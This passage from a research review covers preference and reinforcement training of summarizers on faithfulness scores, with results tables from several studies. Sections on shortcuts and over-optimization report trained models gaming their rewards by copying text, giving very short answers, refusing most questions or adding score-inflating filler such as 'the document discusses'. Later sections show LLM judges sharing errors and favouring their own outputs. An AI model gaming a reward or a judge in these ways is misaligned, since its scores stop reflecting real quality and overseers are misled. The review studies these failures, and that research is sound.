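Two studies compare LLM judges with people and reach different conclusions. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meetings, an LLM judge agreed with two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other on completeness, but not on faithfulness. Its Cohen's kappa with them was 0.76 and 0.71 for completeness and 0.62 and 0.57 for faithfulness. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o judge matched an expert auditor's labels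 on 522 support cases better than ordinary annotators did on almost every measure. However, only one of its three yes-or-no criteria was about truthfulness, while the other two were about whether the summary covered the customer's problem and the agent's promises.

### CONFIT: contrastive training with a speaker task

Before DPO, researchers trained dialogue summarizers on good and bad summaries with contrastive losses, which teach a model to separate the two. CONFIT adds two terms to the usual SFT loss:

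$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}.$$

The contrastive term acts on the model's internal representations of summaries. It pulls the reference and reworded versions of it together and pushes bad summaries away. Tang, Nair and colleagues made the bad summaries in five ways:

- swapping nouns within the reference
- swapping its verbs
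- summarizing a copy of the dialogue with the numbers and years hidden
- summarizing a copy with 30% of the sentences deleted
- summarizing a copy in which BART has guessed replacements for some of the people and things mentioned.

No scorer checks the results. Summaries of shortened dialogues may teach completeness instead, like the omissions in SynFac-Edit.

The speaker term targets pronouns. During training, the model predicts whether two randomly chosen words or messages from the dialogue come from the same speaker. In the cake chat, this should help it learn that the "I" in "I'll get it" refers to Tom.

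People who didn't know which model had written each summary rated its faithfulness from 1 to 10 and marked its errors. The summaries covered 100 SAMSum chats and 20 recorded meetings from the AMI corpus. Each cell shows the result with ordinary SFT, then with CONFIT.

| Model | Faithfulness, chats | Wrong references, chats | Faithfulness, meetings | Wrong references, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
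| BART | 5.54 → 7.25 | 37% → 17% | 4.85 → 5.60 | 35% → 30% |
| Pegasus | 6.26 → 6.77 | 25% → 18% | 5.25 → 5.90 | 35% → 30% |
| T5 | 5.42 → 6.92 | 46% → 13% | 4.15 → 4.95 | 50% → 50% |

Wrong references in chat summaries fell sharply, especially for BART and T5. In meeting summaries, a fall from 35% to 30% is a difference of one summary out of 20. Six of the seven annotators also co-wrote the paper, although hiding the model names limits the bias this could cause.

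Tang, Nair and colleagues credit the speaker term for the fall in wrong references, but they report no results for either term alone. Some of the unfaithful summaries were also meant to reduce wrong references, so contrasting them with faithful ones may have contributed to the fall. The results support the method as a whole but don't show how much of the improvement came from that contrast.

### ChatGPT as a source of good and bad summaries

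Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024), in *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models*, come closer to separating these effects. For each SAMSum or DialogSum conversation, GPT-3.5 wrote three faithful summaries and then edited each one to introduce errors. It produced better incorrect versions when the prompt also asked it to explain the errors.

They fine-tuned three small models, with 406 to 770 million parameters, in four ways. The first was SFT on the human references. The second, distillation, was SFT on the references and GPT-3.5's good summaries. The other two also used the bad summaries. One of these, MarginContrast, adds the loss

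$$\max\Big(0,\; \theta + \max_{y \in N} S(y) - \min_{y \in P} S(y)\Big),$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the good and bad summaries and $S(y)$ is a summary's average log-probability per token. The loss reaches zero only when the least likely good summary scores at least $\theta$ above the most likely bad one. Like Liu and colleagues' ranking loss, it needs no starting model. The fourth method, PairContrast, instead separates the summaries' internal representations, much as CONFIT does.

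The table gives AlignScores from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and model | SFT on references | Distillation | MarginContrast | PairContrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum, BART | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| SAMSum, Pegasus | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| SAMSum, Flan-T5 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DialogSum, BART | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| DialogSum, Pegasus | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| DialogSum, Flan-T5 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

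Distillation raised the score by an average of 0.08 over SFT on references. Adding the bad summaries with PairContrast raised it by another 0.02, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from imitating better summaries. A second evaluator, a GPT-4 prompt called G-Eval, rated PairContrast higher than distillation in three of the six cases and lower in the other three.

Even the small advantage of 0.02 is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues used AlignScore to choose settings and to pick the best version of each model during training, and they did not have people check the trained models' summaries. They did test AlignScore against human labels on four sets of dialogue summaries. Its rank correlation with those labels was between 0.43 and 0.52 on three sets but 0.11 on the fourth, while G-Eval's ranged from 0.53 to 0.60.

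The experiment is good evidence for dropping human references. Flan-T5 trained with PairContrast on 13,000 SAMSum chats scored 0.91 with or without references. It still reached 0.89 with only 300 chats and no references. The references themselves scored 0.80.

### DPO on summaries of speech

*Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* applies DPO to Phi-4MM, a Microsoft model that can summarize a recording without first transcribing it. Training had three stages:

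1. SFT on a million recordings, with summaries that GPT-4.1 had written from the transcripts.
2. Distillation, in which the model wrote its own summaries and GPT-4o, reading text, supplied its probabilities for every next word.
3. DPO on pairs of the model's summaries, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better one.

Distillation improved the English summaries but also introduced hallucinations and repetition. When asked to list the television shows mentioned in one conversation, the model kept repeating "How to Get Away". The DPO stage was meant to remove these problems.

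GPT-4.1 scored the results from 1 to 7. The test sets were Microsoft's own meeting recordings, the AMI meetings, and non-English YouTube recordings.

| Training | Microsoft meetings | AMI meetings | YouTube, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.97 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| SFT and distillation | 6.05 | 5.75 | 4.93 |
| SFT, distillation and DPO | 6.36 | 6.26 | 5.74 |

DPO improved the scores on all three sets, with the largest gains on the YouTube recordings, even though the training data was entirely in English. Without the other two stages, it still raised the released Phi-4MM's scores by 0.51 to 0.67. These comparisons isolate DPO's effect quite well.

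The results don't isolate the effect of faithfulness labels, because GPT-4.1 chose summaries by overall preference. Its scores also combined accuracy, coherence, style, hallucination and instruction following. The paper attributes the gain to fewer hallucinations but gives no hallucination rate, and avoiding endless repetition would also raise the score. Since GPT-4.1 supplied the training preferences as well as the scores, some of the gain may come from learning to match its preferences.

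### GRPO with a judge-based reward

Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, used reinforcement learning on SAMSum and on CSDS, a collection of Chinese customer-service dialogues. For SAMSum, they first fine-tuned Qwen3 on the reference summaries and on reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3, which worked through what each speaker said and wanted. They then trained it by GRPO on a weighted reward:

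$$R = R_{\text{BERTScore}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{ROUGE}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{judge}}.$$

The first three terms compare the summary with the reference. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, and the length term rewards a similar length. The last term is a score from an LLM judge, weighted 40% on covering key information, 30% on understanding what speakers imply, 20% on faithfulness and 10% on conciseness. If all four terms have the same scale, the faithfulness criterion makes up about 7% of the total reward (0.2 out of 2.8). The criterion for implied meaning also penalizes fabrication, so the true share for faithfulness is somewhat higher.

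Mei and colleagues trained versions with and without the judge's term and tested each with Qwen3's reasoning on and off. To measure faithfulness, they split each summary into individual claims and used a Vectara classifier to check them against the chat. A second model estimated which summaries people would prefer.

| Qwen3 on SAMSum | ROUGE-1 | Estimated preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
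| No reasoning, without judge | 48.85 | 0.444 | 0.666 |
| No reasoning, with judge | 47.40 | 0.556 | 0.796 |
| Reasoning, without judge | 50.78 | 0.488 | 0.685 |
| Reasoning, with judge | 49.78 | 0.668 | 0.835 |

Adding the judge raised faithfulness by 0.13 without reasoning and 0.15 with it, and slightly reduced overlap with the references. The gain is large given how little weight faithfulness had in the reward. The judge's other criteria may have contributed, but Mei and colleagues didn't test them separately.

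The absolute faithfulness scores are hard to believe. The classifier gave GPT-5 only 0.614, while Zhou and colleagues' judge found support for 93.1% of GPT-5's claims on everyday chats, some of which also came from SAMSum. Different prompts could explain part of the gap, but the classifier may also reject correct claims that combine several messages. If so, training could raise the score by making summaries follow single messages more closely.

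The GPT models' results also contain an error. Their ROUGE and BERTScore values are identical for SAMSum, a set of English chats, and CSDS, a set of Chinese service calls. The claim to outperform the GPT models depends on those rows, but the comparison between versions of Qwen3 doesn't.

The CSDS results provide no evidence about faithfulness. Mei and colleagues had no suitable faithfulness evaluator for Chinese, so they left out the judge's term and reported only similarity to the references. GRPO raised the ROUGE-1 score of Qwen2.5-7B from 51.11 to 59.05, which mainly shows that a model can learn to match references when rewarded for doing so.

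### How the evidence compares with news

The evidence is stronger for news than for dialogue in two ways. First, Ye and colleagues compared different labels on the same kinds of summary pair, nearly isolating the labels' effect. The closest equivalent for dialogue is from Zhu and colleagues, who compared distillation with and without bad summaries and found that including them added only a small gain. Second, Roit and colleagues' human raters confirmed a large gain on XSum. CONFIT also has human ratings for dialogue, but its training changed several things at once.

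SCOPE's modest gains on SAMSum and FeedSum's pooled results, which include dialogue, add a little support.

Automatic preferences therefore probably help with dialogue too, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. The evidence is weakest for meetings, where CONFIT's human test covered only 20 conversations and the speech study measured only overall quality.

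## What summaries lose when faithfulness scores are optimized

Some of the methods described so far changed more than faithfulness. Roit and colleagues' summarizers dropped places and times, SCOPE's summaries quoted more of the article, and an LLM judge mostly preferred the summaries that Ye and colleagues' models wrote before DPO to those they wrote afterward. A faithfulness score depends only on the statements in a summary, so leaving out a fact doesn't lower the score.

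### Copying, brevity and vagueness

Take another invented news item:

> The council voted on Monday to close Elm Road library in March unless volunteers take it over. A residents' group has until January to submit a plan for running it.

All four summaries below are faithful, but only one is any good.

| Approach | Summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Elm Road library will shut in March unless volunteers run it, and residents must send in their plan by January. | None |
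| Copying | A residents' group has until January to submit a plan for running it. | "It" has nothing to refer to |
| Brevity | Elm Road library may close. | No date, condition or deadline |
| Vagueness | The council made a decision about a library. | Could describe hundreds of meetings |

A scorer like SummaC-ZS would probably rank the full summary last, because that summary combines two source sentences. A better scorer, even a perfect one, would give all four summaries about the same score, so more accurate labels can't solve this problem.

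Shorter summaries are also less likely to contain an error. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a summary with eight claims is free of errors 66% of the time and one with three claims 86% of the time, even though the summarizer is equally accurate on each claim.

If the score is an average over sentences, padding the summary with copied ones works too, and it leaves any error in place.

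### How training finds the shortcuts

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured these effects in a related task, answering questions at length from retrieved passages. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support, according to a version of MiniCheck. If $\rho$ is the share of sentences that the model copies, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the passages support, the reward is

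$$s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

In one dataset, human annotators found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of self-written ones. At those rates, a model that goes from copying 40% of its sentences to copying 75% raises its faithfulness score from 0.919 to 0.955 without writing any better.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. The table shows results on one test set. "Empty" sentences are ones the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All columns except length are percentages.

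| Training | Reward | Correct answers | Length in words | Copied text | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
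| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

With plain GRPO, the model earned close to the maximum reward by giving 14-word answers made mostly of copied text. Each penalty stopped one shortcut but led the model to another. With the copying penalty, for example, it declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions.

DPO did less damage, but it also made answers shorter and increased copying. Training only on pairs whose two answers copied about equally reduced the effect without removing it, and eliminated more than half of the gain in reward. Refusing is a less natural option for a summarizer, so the result about refusals may not carry over, but a summarizer can copy or shorten its output just as easily.

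### Comparing systems at equal abstractiveness

Copying also makes it harder to compare summarizers. *FEQA* (2020) reported that factual errors become more frequent as models write more abstractive sentences, so a new method can look more faithful just because its summaries copy more from the source.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, worked out how to separate the two. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that appear in the source, and proceeded in four steps:

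1. Sort the reference summaries in the training set by coverage and split them into four groups.
2. Fine-tune BART separately on each group. This gives four control models, from very abstractive to very extractive, with no special measures to make any of them faithful.
3. Have people rate the faithfulness of each control model's summaries, and plot the ratings against coverage.
4. Compare any other system with the point on this curve that has the same coverage. The difference is the system's effective faithfulness.

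The experiments used Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from a news story's first sentence, and WikiHow, where the task is to summarize a paragraph of instructions in one sentence. Three crowdworkers judged each of 200 summaries per system. On Gigaword, the most abstractive control model had 50.3% coverage and 71.8% faithfulness, while the most extractive had 86.9% coverage and 89.2% faithfulness. Changing which reference summaries the model learned to imitate therefore raised faithfulness by about 17 points.

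Ladhak and colleagues tested two earlier methods for improving faithfulness. Loss Truncation ignores the training examples that the model predicts worst, and DAE trains only on the words that an entailment-based checker accepts. They also built a selector that checks the four control models' outputs with a fine-tuned version of FactCC and picks the most abstractive one that passes. The table's expected faithfulness at each coverage comes from linear interpolation between the control models.

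| Dataset | System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Expected at this coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | BART, all references | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Gigaword | Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| Gigaword | DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Gigaword | Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |
| WikiHow | BART, all references | 82.8 | 86.9 | 88.2 | −1.2 |
| WikiHow | Loss Truncation | 84.9 | 87.8 | 88.7 | −0.9 |
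| WikiHow | DAE | 84.2 | 88.8 | 88.5 | +0.3 |
| WikiHow | Selector | 78.7 | 87.8 | 86.7 | +1.2 |

The WikiHow rows are based on the assumption that the coverage and faithfulness columns are swapped in the paper's table of control models, because the numbers fit the paper's conclusions only if they are.

Both earlier methods beat ordinary BART on faithfulness, and both copied more. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying, but their Gigaword numbers don't support this. Between BART's coverage and Loss Truncation's, the curve rises by only 0.6 points, while faithfulness rose by 3.8. The data do suggest that neither method consistently beat a model simply trained on more extractive references. Even that is tentative, since with 200 summaries per system a difference of one or two points could be chance.

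The trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness isn't inevitable, either. When Ladhak and colleagues used human ratings to pick the most abstractive faithful output for each Gigaword article, faithfulness reached 98.0% at a coverage of 63.6%. For nearly every article, at least one of the four control models had written a faithful summary, often in fairly original wording.

Preference training needs the same check. In Song and colleagues' experiments, abstractiveness hardly changed under DPO, so copying probably does not explain that gain. Ye and colleagues do not report how much their summaries copy from the source, so it is unclear how much of BART's 24.7-point rise in AlignScore came from copying. The control curve requires references that vary in how much they copy, so it suits some datasets better than others.

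### Scores that rise for irrelevant reasons

Copied text is at least faithful, but Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) showed in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* that scorers can also respond to text that has no bearing on faithfulness. They took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible, and had GPT-4 make other edits that kept the meaning, such as paraphrasing. A good scorer's scores should change with the corrections but not with GPT-4's edits.

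SummaC-Conv didn't score the corrected summaries higher. SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and MiniCheck all gave much higher scores when the researchers left the error in and added a random sentence from the source. This often raised scores at least as much as fixing the error did.

Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for phrases that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and settled on "the document discusses". On its own, this phrase scored on average over 0.2 higher than the real summaries with all three scorers. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, again about as much as correcting the facts. In an example chosen to be striking, a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date scored 0.33 on AlignScore, and 0.76 when it was followed by a filler sentence about the summary entailing the document.

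Ramprasad and Wallace didn't train a summarizer, so they didn't test whether one would learn such a trick. DPO can only pick up a phrase that appears in some of the candidate summaries, but language models often start summaries with words like "The article discusses", so DPO could learn to favor them. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the model keeps writing new summaries, and any phrase that happens to raise the score is rewarded.

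GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, was much less easily misled by filler, but it sometimes relied on prior knowledge instead of the source document. When documents were altered to contradict well-known facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered documents.

### When more training makes summaries worse

A summarizer can also get worse if it is trained too long or drifts too far from its starting point, a problem known as over-optimization. The score being optimized keeps rising, while quality as measured independently rises and then falls.

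Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied this on summaries of Reddit posts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SLiC. IPO trains toward a fixed margin in every pair, while SLiC stops rewarding a margin once it is large enough. They tried seven strengths of the drift penalty for each algorithm, then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries.

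Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the starting model. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a formula from earlier work on RLHF fits the pattern:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. In this formula it is back at its starting level once $d$ is about 2.7 times its best value. The exact shape is uncertain, since a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

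With weak drift penalties, most models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately. The largest model was more resistant, especially when trained with IPO.

The training statistics gave no useful warning. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate.

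One cause is that the preference pairs don't determine most of the model's behavior. Suppose a document has three possible summaries, A, B and C, and the training set contains one pair preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. DPO's loss is the same for a model that writes A half the time and B the other half as for one that writes C almost every time. Ye and colleagues' training data contained such contradictory pairs when the agreement filter wasn't used.

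In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in chat models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Neither wider margins nor a higher likelihood for the chosen responses reliably made the models better. Adding an SFT term to prevent likelihood displacement therefore doesn't guarantee better summaries, even if it keeps the chosen ones likely.

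Repeating DPO in several rounds brings a further risk, because each round usually starts from the previous round's model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that a model that has learned from bad labels then becomes the standard for the next round, and the errors can grow.

These experiments all concern general quality, and none used faithfulness labels. The closest parallel for faithfulness is Pham and colleagues' GRPO run, in which the reward rose to 98.9% while correct answers fell by 18 points.

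### Countermeasures

A developer can control for length by keeping only pairs whose summaries are about equally long, or by balancing the data so that the chosen summary is longer in half the pairs. Balancing seems better for faithfulness. An invented detail usually makes the rejected summary longer, so matching lengths strictly would discard many of the most useful pairs.

There is little evidence for either approach. Ye and colleagues used pairs that were already close in wording, so their lengths couldn't differ much, and the models still left out details. Rafailov and colleagues tested a length correction in the DPO loss, but it was designed for the opposite problem, people's preference for longer text. The correction improved length-adjusted win rates, but quality still peaked and then fell. Controlling length also can't prevent vagueness, since "some workers" has as many words as "twelve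 workers".

Labeling pairs by faithfulness and completeness together has better support. In Song and colleagues' human evaluation, the original Llama-3-8B covered 63.6% of the key facts, and the version trained on averaged sentence and key-fact scores covered 69.7%. The share of sentences containing a key fact rose from 78.4% to 95.9%, and faithfulness also rose. The evaluation shows that faithfulness can improve without a loss of completeness, but it was small and included no model trained on faithfulness alone, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the joint score.

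Averaging the two measures can favor the less faithful summary. A stricter rule would choose a summary only if it is at least as good as the other on both measures and better on at least one. Song and colleagues didn't try this rule.

Pham and colleagues changed GRPO's reward to credit a sentence only if the model didn't copy it, it isn't empty, and the passages support it. They then compared each sentence with all the others sampled for that question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. They tested four models on five datasets. According to evaluators not used in training, the error rate of self-written sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. Copying, refusals and length stayed within the limits they had set.

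Two LLM judges rated these answers about equal to the original models' answers, so reliability improved but overall quality did not. Summarization has no question against which to check whether an output is empty, but a developer could instead require each sentence to contain a key fact.

**Early stopping.** Because quality rises and then falls, it makes sense to save several versions of the model during the first pass through the data and keep the best. That version should be chosen using a held-out evaluator that measures completeness and copying as well as faithfulness. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, warn against using the loss on validation pairs, which is only loosely related to the quality of the model's output. An evaluator used to choose the version is no longer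 independent, so the final results need a different one.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that don't require an evaluator. Both are based on the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next words. The first is a fall in the entropy of these probabilities, which means that probability is concentrating on a few of the ten. The second is a fall in their total, which means that the model's choices are becoming more random. These signs predicted declines in chat quality, but a summarizer that slowly learns to copy might trigger neither.

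As an alternative to stopping, Barla and colleagues train several small DPO adapters on separate parts of the data and combine them so that a response is likely only if every adapter makes it likely. This beat ordinary DPO on chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. For faithfulness pairs, it would help against random labeling errors but not against a scorer's general bias toward short or copied summaries, because every part of the data would reflect that bias.

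### When a shorter summary is what the reader wants

A summary has to leave things out, so some of what looks like a loss may be an improvement. Ye and colleagues argue that the summaries their judge preferred had too much detail and that their own models mostly dropped what was unnecessary. The judge's choices are weak support for this, because its prompt warned against irrelevant details and it still mostly chose the more detailed summaries.

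Song and colleagues provide better support. They treat conciseness as a quality users want, and when they trained a model on faithfulness alone, conciseness rose sharply while completeness hardly changed. So most of what the model dropped can't have been key facts.

How much a summary can acceptably omit depends on whether the reader can go on to read the article. Someone deciding whether to open an article loses little from "Elm Road library may close", because they can click through for the rest. A resident who sees only that sentence won't learn about the January deadline. Ye and colleagues also say that the right balance depends on how the summary is used.

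This defense applies better to brevity than to copying or vagueness. Few readers want a copied sentence whose "it" refers to nothing, or a headline so general that it would fit any council meeting. Developers who want short summaries can also request them in the prompt instead of getting them as a side effect of training. They could then compare the model before and after training at the same requested length to see whether training had made its claims more reliable or only reduced their number.

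## Errors that the judge shares with the summarizer

A judge can miss errors in a summary because it makes the same mistakes as the summarizer. This problem is separate from that of copied or vague summaries, which can earn high scores even from a scorer that makes no mistakes. Suppose a summary of the warehouse item says "Twelve night-shift workers escaped a fire in Leeds." The fire broke out at night, so "night-shift" is a natural guess, but the item doesn't support it. The twelve could have been day staff working late. A judge that makes the same guess will pass the sentence.

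### When wrong labels follow a pattern

If a judge mislabels 30% of pairs at random, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, so the summarizer still learns to favor faithful summaries.

Suppose instead that in one pair in five, the wrong summary's error is a plausible added detail like the night shift. The judge chooses the wrong summary in 90% of those pairs and in 15% of the rest. It still mislabels 30% of pairs overall, but the best margin is now −2.20 for pairs with an added detail and 1.73 for the others. DPO would train the summarizer to add plausible details and to avoid other errors.

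The judge's scores could improve even as summaries become less faithful. Suppose that before training, 30% of summaries contain an ordinary error and another 20% contain an added detail, and that after training these shares are 10% and 45%. If the judge catches every ordinary error but misses every added detail, its scores would show unfaithful summaries falling from 30% to 10%, while the true share rose from 50% to 55%.

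A judge can also miss an error without preferring it. If two summaries differ only in a detail that the judge overlooks, they tie. The pair is then either dropped or labeled at random, so the summarizer learns nothing about that detail. But many judges also consider how informative a summary is, and such a judge could pick an unfaithful "twelve night-shift workers" over "twelve workers" for its extra detail.

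Roit and colleagues' entailment scorer had a blind spot of this kind for small additions, which limited the gain from training but did not reverse it.

### Why three judges may be no better than one

One precaution is to use several judges. Suppose three judges each mislabel 30% of pairs and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 = 0.216.$$

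Keeping only the pairs on which all three judges agree makes the labels more accurate. All three are right on 34.3% of pairs and wrong on 2.7%, so 37% of the data remains and 7.3% of the remaining labels are wrong.

Both methods depend on the judges being independent. The table compares independent judges with judges that always agree, and with judges that always agree on half the pairs and are independent on the other half.

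| How the judges err | Majority vote: wrong labels | Unanimous pairs: share kept | Unanimous pairs: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 21.6% | 37.0% | 7.3% |
| Together on half the pairs | 25.8% | 68.5% | 23.9% |
| Always together | 30.0% | 100% | 30.0% |

Most of the benefit disappears when the judges share half their verdicts. The judges also agree more often as the labels get worse, so a high agreement rate doesn't prove accuracy. Three independent judges that were each wrong on only 12% of pairs would also agree unanimously about 68% of the time, but only 0.3% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish that case from the middle row of the table.

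### FaithBench and the cases that detectors dispute

*FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of disputed summaries, offers a partial test of these calculations. Its creators chose articles from Vectara's leaderboard on whose summaries hallucination detectors often disagreed. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the benchmark covers 75 articles with ten summaries each. The summaries come from ten language models in eight families, and human annotators marked the hallucinations in them. Besides "consistent" and "hallucinated", the annotators could use two labels for gray areas, "questionable" and "benign".

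Detectors reached only about 50% accuracy on these summaries, close to chance, partly because of how the summaries were selected. When two detectors disagree about whether a summary is faithful, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on disputed summaries is 50%, however good they are elsewhere. This applies only loosely here because FaithBench selected whole articles, which brought in some summaries on which detectors agreed. *FaithBench* cautions that its rankings don't carry over to all summaries.

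The low accuracy supports discarding pairs on which scorers disagree, as an agreement filter does. But it provides little evidence about shared errors. Detectors don't disagree about an unfaithful summary that they all accept, so selecting for disagreement made such summaries less likely to enter the benchmark.

FaithJudge, the later system from the same line of work, helps LLM judges by putting human-annotated examples in the prompt. This makes its results hard to compare with those of unaided detectors, but they do include a test of voting:

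| Judge | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 |
| Majority of these three | 80.7 |
| o3-mini-high | 84.0 |

If the three judges' mistakes were independent, their majority vote should reach roughly 86%, nearly 7 points above GPT-4o. On real summaries, the vote gained only 1.2 points, and one stronger judge did better than the vote. The three used the same kind of prompt, which may have made their mistakes more alike.

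### How alike models' mistakes are

Larger measurements come from multiple-choice tests, where it is easy to see whether two models chose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions and 349 models on about 12,000 questions that mostly had ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

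Kim and colleagues then estimated which models make the most similar mistakes. On the four-option questions, a shared developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average models. On the other set, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 7, and a shared architecture added 8.

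Models from different companies are also not necessarily different models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

One fairly innocent explanation for the effect of accuracy is that strong models make fewer mistakes, and many of those that remain may be on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They checked whether difficulty was responsible and found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions.

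Their measure of similarity is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models agree if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Zero means the two models agree no more often than they would by chance at those accuracies.

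Goel and colleagues tested nine LLM judges, which marked other models' written answers to hard exam questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

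These judges had to rely on their own knowledge, whereas a faithfulness judge can read the document. That should make some shared errors less likely, especially those caused by a false belief about the world. It helps less when the judge and the summarizer misread the document in the same way.

Goel and colleagues also tested training, which is closer to how preference labels are used. Models of 1 to 3 billion parameters labeled data for 15 language tasks, and larger models trained on the labels. The larger models gained less on tasks where their mistakes were already similar to the labeler's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This doesn't prove that similarity reduced the gains, since nobody varied the labeler's similarity while holding its other properties fixed.

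The same experiment gives some reason for optimism, because the trained models didn't simply copy the mistakes of the models that labeled their data. They ended up 3.3 points more accurate than their labelers. Goel and colleagues also looked at test questions that the labeler got wrong but that the larger model could answer after training on correct labels. The model trained on the labeler's answers still got 71.9% of these right.

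More recent models still share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from weak models outvoting strong ones.

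### Judges that favor their own summaries

A judge may also favor a summary because the judge itself wrote it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models summarize 1,000 XSum articles and 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the probability the model gave its own summary.

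| Judge | Preference for own summary, XSum | Preference for own summary, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.912 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.582 | 0.431 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.511 | 0.505 |

GPT-4 clearly favored its own summaries, but GPT-3.5 preferred the alternatives on CNN/DailyMail. Averaged over the study's tasks, Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the summaries swapped places, so it was mostly choosing by position. Its scores near 0.5 therefore aren't evidence of fairness.

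GPT-4 may have preferred its own summaries partly because they were better. It was the strongest of the three models, and the human-written alternatives included XSum references, which often contain unsupported details. An unbiased judge might also have chosen GPT-4's summaries most of the time. Panickssery and colleagues had no human quality ratings to check this, which they list as a limitation.

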